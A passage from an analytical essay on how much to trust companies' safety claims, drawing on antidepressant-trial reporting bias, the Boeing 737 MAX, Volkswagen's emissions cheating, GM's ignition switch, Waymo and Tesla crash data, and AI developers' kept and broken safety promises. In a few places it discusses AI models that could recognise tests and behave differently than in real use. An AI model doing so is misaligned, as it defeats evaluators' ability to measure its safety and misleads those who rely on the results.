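A company can favour its drug before a trial begins by choosing what to compare it with. Oostrom found that companies tend to test their drugs against weaker competitors. Giving the competitor at a high dose can also make the company's drug look milder, whether or not anyone intended it, because high doses tend to cause more side effects. In Study 329, patients on the competitor, imipramine, took an average of 206 mg a day, compared with 140 mg in six earlier trials in adults. An AI developer can gain in a similar way by comparing a new model only with its own previous one, as OpenAI did in the test with off-limits targets.

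After seeing the results, the company can emphasise the measures that turned out well, or not publish at all. Oostrom tried to estimate how much each stage contributes to the effect of sponsorship. Observable differences in trial design, such as dose, length and the severity of patients' illness, explained about 4% of the effect, though the margin of error extended to 45%. Unpublished trials could explain between half and nine tenths of it, depending on how many there are. For this estimate she had to assume that the unpublished trials she couldn't find resembled those she could find.

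Little of this evidence involves invented data, though comparisons of this kind would not easily detect it. Le Noury and colleagues found no significant discrepancies in Study 329's main figures on whether the drug worked. The article was misleading because of what it emphasised and how it grouped the harms.

Trial registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change its measures. Before enrolling patients, researchers enter the trial in a public registry, often along with the measure they will use to judge it. Outsiders can then notice if the trial is never published or the measure changes. Leading medical journals made registration a condition of publication for trials starting from July 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register many trials and report their results.

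Oostrom found that the effect of sponsorship was significantly smaller after 2005. This fits the improvement Turner and colleagues found, but neither study can separate the effect of registration from the effects of other changes at the time, including lawsuits and growing disapproval of hidden trials. Enforcement has also been weak. Turner and colleagues report that the government has left more than $5 billion in potential fines under the 2007 law uncollected.

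Even without fines, registration lets readers draw conclusions when a trial's results go unpublished. Among the older antidepressants, 22 of the 23 unpublished trials had not succeeded. Suppose a doctor thought a registered trial was 70% likely to have succeeded, then learned that it was unpublished. If unpublished trials still followed that pattern, the doctor should lower the estimate to 9%. The drop should be smaller where many successful trials also go unpublished.

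### Turning the antidepressant record into a discount

Most of the favourable articles were right. Of the 48 older antidepressant trials that were published as successes, the FDA agreed about 37, or 77%. Psychiatric News notes that each drug still beat the placebo when Turner and colleagues combined all its trials. Even if bias explained all of the 1.27 ratio that Lundh and colleagues found, about 79 of every 100 favourable company results would also have been favourable under another funder.

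To turn the antidepressant record into a discount, suppose that an AI developer runs the disinterested tester's test from the earlier example, which 95% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones pass. Suppose also that its passes and failures reach the public as the older antidepressant trials did. Then 97.4% of passes appear as passes, and so do 30.6% of failures:

chance of an all-clear if the model is safe = 0.95 × 0.974 + 0.05 × 0.306 ≈ 0.94

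chance of an all-clear if it is unsafe = 0.10 × 0.974 + 0.90 × 0.306 ≈ 0.37

| | Older antidepressants | Newer antidepressants |
|---|---|---|
| Successes published as successes | 37 of 38 | 15 of 15 |
| Other trials published as successes | 11 of 36 | 2 of 15 |
| Likelihood ratio of the all-clear | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Belief after it, from 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Discount, compared with the tester's 0.96 | about 10 points | about 5 points |

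The share of failures that appear as successes also gives a rough estimate of *h*, the chance of a faithful report. For the older drugs, *h* is about 0.7, and for the newer ones it is about 0.87. Both are well above the value of roughly 0.4 for the company in the running example.

This calculation assumes that the FDA judged each trial correctly and that companies report safety tests the same way they report tests of whether a drug works. The omitted deaths and suicides suggest that reporting on safety may be worse. The calculation also assumes that the developer ran only the test that gave the all-clear. If there were others that the reader does not know about, as there were for vilazodone, the discount should be larger. The figure for the newer drugs depends heavily on the two failures published as a success. If there had been four such failures, the ratio would have been 2.8.

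Discounts of 5 and 10 points for AI developers are more likely to be too small than too large. Drug companies published misleading articles even though a regulator held the full results, and usually no regulator holds AI developers' full results. But system cards often include unflattering results, whereas only 3 of the 36 older antidepressant trials that had not clearly succeeded were published as such.

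An average discount will also be wrong for many individual claims. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, the benefit of fluoxetine (Prozac) was 10% smaller in the FDA's data than in the published data, while the benefit of nefazodone was 41% smaller. A doctor who cut both published figures by a quarter, roughly the average correction, would have underestimated fluoxetine's benefit and overestimated nefazodone's, and she could not have known which was which without the FDA's data.

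## How far aircraft and car makers' own safety reports held up

Researchers could check drug companies' published claims against the FDA's files. Regulators of aircraft and cars depend more on manufacturers' own findings. When those findings were wrong, outsiders usually found out through crashes, lawsuits or road tests.

### Boeing staff who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify every American-made aircraft before anyone can sell it, but the law lets it delegate much of the work. Boeing pays employees called authorized representatives to check its designs against FAA rules on the agency's behalf. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes the current scheme, which dates from 2005. Company employees often do more than 90% of the certification work. Other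 countries' regulators also delegate, because manufacturers know their own products best and regulators have few staff.

The FAA meant to delegate the review of well-understood, low-risk designs and keep new or critical ones for itself. On the 737 MAX, it delegated 28 of 87 tasks to Boeing in 2013, and 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it certified the plane. In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorized representatives who responded said they had felt "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

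### What Boeing left out about the 737 MAX

The 737 MAX updated a plane that the FAA first certified in 1967. Its larger engines made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilot. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the plane's angle to the oncoming air, so a single faulty sensor could trigger it repeatedly.

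Boeing had a large financial reason to play MCAS down. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for pilots moving to the MAX from the previous 737. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and could buy 191 more, so this contract alone put $200 million to nearly $400 million at stake.

In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing repeated the finding in at least six internal documents, but the House committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, airlines or pilots. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". An authorized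 representative agreed.

In March 2016 Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Within hours the company asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The officials who gave permission did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing also made at least one claim that it knew was false. A standard warning meant to tell pilots when the plane's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and planned to fix it in 2020, when it expected to introduce the larger MAX 10. A year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the warning as if it worked.

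On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS, software that automatically pushes the plane's nose down. Boeing was not the only company at fault, since Lion Air's sensor was a refurbished part from a repair firm whose certificate the FAA later revoked.

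At least four authorized representatives knew about the 10-second test, and none told the FAA. If each had independently had a 50% chance of reporting it, the chance that all four would stay silent was only 6%. Probably each had little inclination to report it, or they all responded to the same pressures and the same rule, which did not require disclosure. Insiders may therefore all keep quiet even when their job is to represent the regulator.

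Democratic staff wrote the House report, and Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. But it relies heavily on Boeing's own documents, and the criminal case supports the report's central charge. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing accepted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that set training requirements. A court later held that relatives of people killed in the crashes were victims of that deception, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. A jury acquitted one of the two pilots in 2022, and no individual has been convicted.

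The settlement cost Boeing $2.5 billion, including a $243.6 million fine, according to Fortune's *Boeing pleads guilty to fraud in fatal 737 Max crashes* (2024). In May 2024 prosecutors found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the Justice Department agreed to drop the charge, and Boeing agreed to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, according to PBS's *DOJ reaches deal to allow Boeing to avoid prosecution over 737 Max*. The judge dismissed the case that November.

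Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the certification complied with FAA regulations. This may be largely true, because the rules did not require Boeing to disclose the 10-second test. An AI developer can likewise fully comply with its safety framework and still withhold the most important result, if the framework does not require disclosing it.

### Aviation's low accident rate

Flying has nevertheless become extremely safe under delegated certification. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights worldwide in 2024, or one in about 5.8 million. When regulators grounded the MAX, it had crashed twice in roughly 600,000 flights. At the 2024 rate, the chance of two or more fatal accidents in that many flights is about 1 in 200. Airlines make so many flights that an unusually dangerous plane can be identified quickly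 from its accident record.

The low accident rate shows that delegation is compatible with safety, but it does not show how truthful manufacturers' reports are. Planes have backup systems, pilots train for failures, and airlines learn from incidents that crews report in confidence. These protections can prevent a crash even when a manufacturer's report is wrong. There is also no comparable group of modern airliners that regulators certified without the manufacturers' help.

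The FAA has recently compared Boeing's safety checks more directly with its own. It took over the final checks on each new MAX in 2019 and on each new 787 in 2022. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA did the checks in alternate weeks. By July 2026 the FAA had concluded that its findings and Boeing's were similar, and it let Boeing certify all these planes again, according to *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy* (Funk, 2026).

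This is good evidence about Boeing's final checks, because the company and the regulator were inspecting similar planes. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing them, so its inspectors had a reason to be especially careful. The final checks also establish whether a finished plane is fit to fly, whereas the problem with MCAS was in an approved design. The result is therefore weak evidence of how candid Boeing would be about a new design that was behind schedule.

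The FAA has also relaxed the limit on MAX production that it imposed after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, raising it from 38 planes a month to 47 by the summer of 2026. *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency certified the MAX 10 in October after years of delays, which triggers new safety requirements across the MAX fleet.

### Cars that recognised the test

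In the United States, car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates afterwards. Emissions rules are stricter because manufacturers need government approval before they can sell a car, but Volkswagen got that approval for its diesels by cheating on the test.

From the 2009 model year, software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect when a car was being tested on a laboratory's rollers. It ran the pollution controls properly during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. A car that exceeded the limit on the road was as certain to pass as one that met it, so even with an honest laboratory, a pass had a likelihood ratio of 1 and was no evidence that the car was clean.

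In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University who were not looking for fraud uncovered the problem by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta's emissions were 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat's were 5 to 20 times, while a BMW's mostly stayed within it. For more than a year after the researchers published, Volkswagen told regulators that technical faults and unusual driving conditions had caused the results. It confessed in September 2015, after regulators threatened not to approve its next models. By then the cars had been on sale for about seven years, and some 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Volkswagen pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017 and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties.

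AI models that recognise tests pose a similar problem, but Volkswagen's engineers wrote their test-detecting software on purpose, so some people inside the company always knew. An AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, and then no insider can expose the problem. Testers can catch both by measuring behaviour in conditions that the product can't distinguish from ordinary use. OpenAI attempted this by replaying real coding conversations, but it ran the test itself, whereas the West Virginia researchers didn't need Volkswagen's permission to drive its cars.

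### General Motors' ignition switch

General Motors (GM) took even longer to reveal a defect that was killing people. From the 2003 model year, it sold small cars with an ignition switch so weak that a heavy key ring or a knock could turn it out of the "run" position. The engine then stalled and the airbags lost power. GM engineers knew about the stalling by 2005, but the company treated it as an inconvenience to customers and rejected a fix. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number, so the company's records did not show that the switch had changed.

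The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, had reports of crashes in which these cars' airbags failed to open. One of its officials proposed an investigation in 2007, but the agency saw no clear pattern and declined. The explanation came from a lawsuit over the death of Brooke Melton, a nurse who crashed in Georgia in 2010. An engineer working for her family's lawyer compared the switch from her car with a newer one and found that they differed inside.

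GM began recalling cars with a defective ignition switch in February 2014, more than a decade after the first of them went on sale. It eventually recalled about 2.6 million. The company at first linked the switch to 13 deaths, but its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124. In 2015 GM agreed to pay $900 million and admitted that it had concealed the defect from NHTSA.

Investigators may learn little from even a large number of crashes until somebody suspects a common cause, because they could blame each crash on speed, alcohol or an unfastened seat belt. A chatbot's contribution to a suicide could be just as hard to separate from other causes, and a court's power to demand internal records may again matter more than the number of cases.

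### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, claimed in September 2026 that its cars had been in 82% (841) fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). Outsiders can test claims like this because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes and Waymo voluntarily publishes how far its cars drive without a human at the wheel.

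The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that insurers fund, studied driverless-car crashes from 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) began with 1,692 crash records from all driverless-car companies and had 736 crashes left after removing duplicates and irrelevant incidents. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. This step mattered because companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers leave about half of all crashes unreported.

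| | Waymo without a driver | Human drivers, same areas |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven | about 50 million | about 222 billion |
| Crashes per million miles | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Injury crashes per million miles | 0.28 | 1.49 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% confidence interval of 60% to 75%. Its injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to the company's own later figure, though the periods and methods differ. The advantage varied by city, from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where there was little data, Waymo did about the same as human drivers.

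The study still relied on Waymo for the mileage and for descriptions of the crashes, nearly all of which had some text blacked out. But only very large errors could reverse the result. The researchers counted 64 Waymo crashes that a person would report, and human drivers would have had about 203 over the same distance. For Waymo's true record to be no better than that of human drivers, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage more than threefold, or the researchers would have to have wrongly excluded about 139 of the 308 driverless Waymo crashes that they judged too minor.

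Waymo could also have failed to report crashes or left out details, as its former rival Cruise once did. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later admitted to filing a false report and paid a $500,000 fine. Mandatory reporting does not guarantee honesty, but to distort its safety record substantially, Waymo would have had to hide many crashes that other drivers, passengers and police officers knew about.

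The findings do not cover motorways. Waymo's driverless cars did not use them in those years, so the researchers excluded human crashes there too. About half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, which left fewer people to injure. Teoh and colleagues also point out that crashing at a lower rate than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

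The study also shows that a clean record is weak evidence about rare harms. None of the reported crashes was fatal, but human drivers were involved in only about one fatal crash per 45 million miles on comparable roads. A fleet with the same rate would have no fatal crashes in 50 million miles about a third of the time. So although the data can show that Waymo has fewer crashes than human drivers, they cover too few miles to show that it has fewer deaths.

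### Tesla's figures

Tesla's claims are harder to test because its Full Self-Driving software requires human supervision. Its crash record therefore reflects both the software and the people who correct its mistakes. Tesla promotes the software as having nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to the critic's newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026). Motorhead calls Tesla's method lax and argues that crashes have recently risen faster than mileage.

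Part of the explanation may be a shift toward city driving, which is more complex. In Tesla's own reports, city driving rose from 36% to 42% of the software's mileage between November 2025 and October 2026. This could raise the crash rate even if the software had not become worse, so a single average for all roads is a poor basis for either side's argument.

In *Tesla's record month*, Electrek's Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, including four fatal ones. This was a record, but the count doesn't measure crashes per mile. The rate would be 2.4 per million miles if the cars had driven 100 million miles, and 0.24 if they had driven a billion.

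Tesla also runs robotaxis, but outsiders don't know their driverless mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that Waymo publishes this figure and other companies do not, so outsiders cannot calculate those companies' crash rates. Waymo has shown that publishing it is feasible, which makes the other companies' failure to do so somewhat suspicious. However, Tesla's fleet is much newer, and a crash rate based on few miles would be unreliable anyway.

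On 3 September 2026 Tesla began commercial service in Austin with the Cybercab, a car without a steering wheel or pedals, which it had certified as meeting all applicable federal safety standards. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit to examine the data behind that certification and how far it depended on Tesla's decision that some standards did not apply (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). Neither step is a finding against Tesla. But the audit is relevant to AI developers too, because a company that decides which tests apply to its product can pass all of them and still leave an important danger untested.

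### What carries over to AI

When drugs, aircraft and cars fail, they leave records. Doctors can follow patients, investigators can recover wreckage, and courts can demand documents. AI developers face some of the same checks, but those checks work better for common harms than for rare ones.

| What exposed or tested the claim | Closest equivalent for AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two MAX crashes in about 600,000 flights | Incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in | The worst harms may have no earlier examples |
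| Road tests of Volkswagens | Outside tests of publicly available models | Outsiders cannot test models that a company uses only internally |
| The Melton family's lawsuit | Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users | Nobody can sue over a catastrophe that has not happened |
| Waymo's crash reports and mileage | Incident reports, with figures for how much people use each model | Some misuse leaves no trace that the developer can see |

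Suppose a developer estimates that its models have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. Five years would pass without a catastrophe 99.5% of the time if that estimate were right, and 95.1% of the time if the true chance were 1%. Five safe years therefore favour the developer's estimate by a likelihood ratio of only about 1.05. Near misses can provide more evidence, but only if people recognise and report them.

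AI developers may also release a new model after only a few months, whereas an airliner's design may stay in service for decades, so evidence about it accumulates. An old AI model's good record is some evidence about the new one, but the 737 MAX shows the danger of relying on it. Earlier 737s had flown for half a century without MCAS, so nobody could tell from their record whether MCAS was safe.

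AI should be easier to check than aircraft in one respect, because a tester can run the same model thousands of times at little cost and try situations too dangerous to create on a plane full of passengers. This advantage is largest for measurable behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests. It shrinks if the model can distinguish tests from real use, or if the harm depends on how people and institutions respond.

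The Boeing, Volkswagen and GM cases can't show how often companies make false safety claims, because such cases become famous only when a claim is false and someone finds out. For example, ten known scandals among 10,000 safety claims could mean that 20 claims were false and half were exposed, or that 5,000 were false and one in 500 was exposed.

The scandals are more useful for suggesting what to ask than for estimating how often safety claims are wrong. When an AI company reports that its product is safe, a reader can ask whether an alarming result stayed in internal documents, as the result of Boeing's 10-second test did, or whether the product could have detected that it was being tested, as Volkswagen's cars did. To estimate how often such claims are wrong, the reader needs a set of claims that somebody checked whether or not they had caused a scandal, as researchers did with antidepressant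 trials.

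## AI developers' record of keeping safety promises

Nobody has checked a full set of AI developers' safety claims against the facts, as researchers did with antidepressant trials. The closest substitute is the companies' record on eight voluntary commitments to the White House, which cover matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Fifteen companies signed them in 2023, and Apple signed in 2024. Promising to do something is different from reporting that no danger was found, but a company's record on promises gives some idea of how seriously it takes its public statements.

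### The White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. They searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 and gave a point wherever the documents showed the company had kept its promise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

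The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%.

The gap between the two groups is weak evidence that the later signatories care less about keeping their promises. Some of the commitments suit companies that build their own models, which several later signatories mostly don't do. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments were also closer to the first group's ordinary business practices than to the second's. If so, some companies scored high because they had promised things they were going to do anyway.

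The study's main weakness is that it scores companies on public evidence of compliance, so a company that kept a promise without publishing anything about it got no point. This probably matters most for the security of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because companies have good reason not to describe their defences against theft in detail. The average score for weight security was about 17%, and eleven companies got zero.

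The scoring could also be generous. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many because they made no models that produce either.

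The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is more recent, but it grades safety practices, not how many promises each company kept. OpenAI led on risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Overall, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. The three failing grades went to xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral. Mistral objected that the method penalises developers of open models, whose customers can add their own safety controls, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

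The index also records that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI between 2024 and 2026, a change that may not show up in a count of kept promises. In February 2025, Google removed its pledge not to build AI for weapons, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments that share their values. That may be a good reason, but anyone who relied on the old pledge would have been wrong about what Google would do.

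### Promises dropped and promises kept

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received close to that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. By then both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but his account fits what Fortune's sources said.

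OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups. This explains the reorganisation but not the missing computing power. The company could argue that the four years run until July 2027 and that alignment research elsewhere counts towards the total. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, partly because it never made clear how it would calculate the 20%.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in 2023, not of what it would have later. If the company's computing power tripled every year, the pledged amount would be less than 1% of the total by the start of the fourth year. The promise probably counts as broken, and that is somewhat worse because keeping it would have taken little computing power.

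Anthropic changed its promises more openly. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or hold back a model if its safeguards fell behind the model's abilities, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it removed these unilateral commitments, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would fall behind its rivals and do little to reduce overall risk. The revised policy added regular risk reports, including the August report that disclosed the gap in its biological-weapons filters.

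The argument has some force, since a pause by one company leaves the others free to carry on. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the commitments, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping is expensive. *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, warns that looser commitments speed up development, which gives every company more reason to loosen them further. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, the institute's chief scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, argues that the policy itself had always concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. A company can still hold back after dropping a promise to do so, though, and in November 2026 Anthropic delayed training its next model when no such commitment required it to.

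Both companies have also kept promises. The White House commitments listed the dangers that companies should test for, from biological weapons to loss of control over autonomous systems. Wang and colleagues found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had covered the whole list. They were also the only companies to give the US government's AI safety institute direct access to their models for risk assessments.

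Anthropic kept a safety promise in May 2025, after making it easier to keep. Its policy required stronger protections for models above a certain level of danger, and it first applied them when it released Claude Opus 4. A week earlier, it had narrowed the requirement so that the protections no longer had to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model's weights.

### Turning a record into a starting estimate

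A reader can use a record like this to estimate how likely a company is to keep its next promise. Statisticians often describe an uncertain opinion about a probability with a *beta distribution*, which has two numbers, here roughly the number of promises kept and the number broken. Someone who starts from Beta(2, 2) thinks the company is as likely to keep a promise as to break it, about as firmly as if she had already seen it keep two and break two.

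Each kept promise adds one to the first number, and each broken promise adds one to the second. The estimate is the first number divided by the sum of both. If the company then keeps seven promises out of ten, she moves to Beta(9, 5):

estimate = (2 + 7) / (4 + 10) = 9/14 ≈ 0.64

The raw record is 0.70, but ten promises are not many, so her starting opinion still pulls the estimate towards 0.50.

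The new claim may differ in kind from the old promises. Publishing a report on time, for instance, is only weak evidence of whether a company would admit that its model had failed a test. If she counts each old promise as half a promise, she adds 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 7 and 3. The estimate becomes 5.5/9, or about 0.61, and is less certain, as measured by the standard deviation in the table.

| Weight of each past promise | Estimate | Standard deviation |
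|---|---|---|
| None (starting opinion) | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| One eighth | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| One half | 0.61 | 0.15 |
| Full | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The same method turns OpenAI's score of 25 out of 30 in the White House study into an estimate of 27/34, or 0.79. That gives the score too much weight, because the 30 questions come from only eight commitments and the answers often come from the same documents. Treating the score as eight promises, 83% of them kept, lowers the estimate to 0.72.

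A reader with no better estimate could use 0.61 as her value of *h*, the chance of a faithful report, although keeping promises is not the same as reporting test results faithfully. If the company's test were as accurate as the disinterested tester's, its all-clear would then have a likelihood ratio of about 2.2 and raise her belief that a model is safe from 0.70 to 0.83. The discount is about 12 points, slightly more than the 10 points based on the older antidepressant trials. Using 0.64 instead would raise her belief to 0.84, so the choice between full and half weight makes little difference here.

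### What a good record can hide

Which promises are counted matters much more. Outsiders can count a promise only if they can find out whether the company kept it, and a company has most reason to keep the promises that outsiders can check. Suppose a company keeps 95% of those and 40% of the rest. After ten promises that outsiders could check, a reader would estimate the chance that the company keeps a promise at about 82%, roughly twice the correct figure for a promise that nobody can check. A longer record of promises that outsiders could check would make the reader more confident, but it would not bring her estimate closer to 40%.

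The White House scores show some of this pattern. All sixteen companies reported what their models can do, which also promotes their products. Only seven belonged to a forum that demonstrably shared information about risks, and none met the commitment to support efforts to educate citizens about the technology. The pattern isn't conclusive, because a study of public documents will always find more evidence for promises to publish than for promises to act in private.

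Old promises also become less relevant as companies change. The two people who led OpenAI's team on controlling advanced AI left within a year of the 20% pledge. Anthropic was a private start-up when it made its first scaling policy. On 19 November 2026 it sold shares for more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Its reputation for safety is now worth more, but each model it releases is also worth more. If a reader halves a promise's weight for each year that has passed, a promise from three years ago counts for an eighth, and a record of keeping seven out of ten such promises raises her estimate only to 0.55.

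Revised policies are harder to score. For a company that has kept seven promises, broken two and revised one before it came due, the estimate is 0.64 if the revision counts as a broken promise, 0.69 if it is left out, and 0.71 if it counts as kept. One revision makes little difference, but a company that always rewrites a promise before it becomes inconvenient would never break one, and readers could learn nothing from its perfect record about what it will do under pressure. Anthropic reissued its scaling policy three more times in the months after February 2026, so this is a practical difficulty.

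When a company openly withdraws a promise, readers should expect less of its remaining promises, but they don't have to doubt its reports about its tests. Anthropic's February revision should therefore lower a reader's confidence that the company would stop if it found a serious danger. It should have much less effect on her confidence that the company would report the danger. A change that a company hides or misdescribes, however, bears directly on *h*.

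### The dispute over Anthropic

In 2025 a critic published an essay arguing that Anthropic is untrustworthy. The critic wrote that early investors had understood from the company's leaders that it would not release models that advanced the state of the art, but that in March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and advertised it as ahead of its rivals. Some employees had replied that this was a general aim at the time and never a commitment. Without a public document, outsiders cannot tell whether the company broke a promise or the investors read too much into a conversation.

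The critic's complaints about documents are easier to assess because anyone can compare the published versions. In its 2023 scaling policy, Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. According to the essay, later versions omitted this commitment, and no announcement or list of changes mentioned the removal. In October 2024, Anthropic also removed a commitment to define the next level of safety tests before reaching it, and acknowledged this only in the notes to a later version.

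Anthropic had also asked some departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that they had signed. It publicly promised not to enforce them in July 2024, after an outsider had drawn attention to them and two months after the scandal over OpenAI's agreements. A co-founder said the company regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could disclose them. A former employee replied that the one he signed had explicitly forbidden disclosure. This exchange bears more directly on *h* than anything else in the essay, because someone with the document disputed the company's statement of fact. However, it is only one statement, and the wording may have varied between agreements.

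In reply, some readers agreed that the evidence of questionable conduct was worth collecting in one place but thought the critic had interpreted it uncharitably. One would have preferred a few well-documented charges to a long list that created general distrust. Another asked how much of the gap between words and actions reflected deception and how much reflected leaders changing their minds. In a related discussion, an OpenAI employee similarly argued that leaders at both companies have to update their views because the field keeps changing.

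The critic had anticipated this defence, arguing that if Anthropic's leaders were simply learning, some of their changes of mind should have made the company stricter and others laxer, but all of them went in the convenient direction. This reasoning is sound if the critic's list of changes is complete. If a company that learns honestly is equally likely to tighten or loosen a policy at each change, and one that follows its commercial interests loosens it 90% of the time, then five loosenings in five changes would be about 19 times as likely for the second company.

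But a critic can select evidence just as a company can. If there were ten changes and the critic listed five that loosened the policy, the honest company would have made at least five such changes 62% of the time, and the ratio would fall to about 1.6. Anthropic has also made its policy stricter in some ways, such as by adding risk reports and agreeing to host embedded evaluators. Competition could also lead an honest company to loosen its policy several times in a row. The essay should therefore lower a reader's trust in Anthropic, but by less than the length of its list suggests.

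On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of using "safety branding" to win over investors, employees and the public while racing to build AI that improves itself, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also cited the February change and accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

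The number of signatures adds little evidence, because most signatories have no inside knowledge of Anthropic and they all endorsed the same text. Their variety is more interesting, since they include both campaigners who want to stop AI development and people who want to speed it up. But both groups have reasons to want Anthropic's reputation to suffer. The first opposes its products, and many in the second oppose the regulation it supports. The signatories also include the 2025 essay's author and Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, so a reader shouldn't count the essay, the index and the statement as three independent judgements.

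The charges also differ in kind. Anthropic has long argued that people worried about AI should build it so that less careful companies don't lead the field. Someone can think that strategy reckless without finding anything false in the company's reports. The charge that Anthropic "quietly weakened its safety pledges" fits its earlier unannounced edits better than the February change, which it announced. The charge that it is "not a safe AI company" is as vague as "made safe for general use", because neither sets a standard for a company to meet.

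Anthropic had answered a similar accusation in September, after Jacob Coxon resigned. It claimed to have "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and said it had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It also pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its scaling policy, which by then no longer committed it to pause unilaterally.

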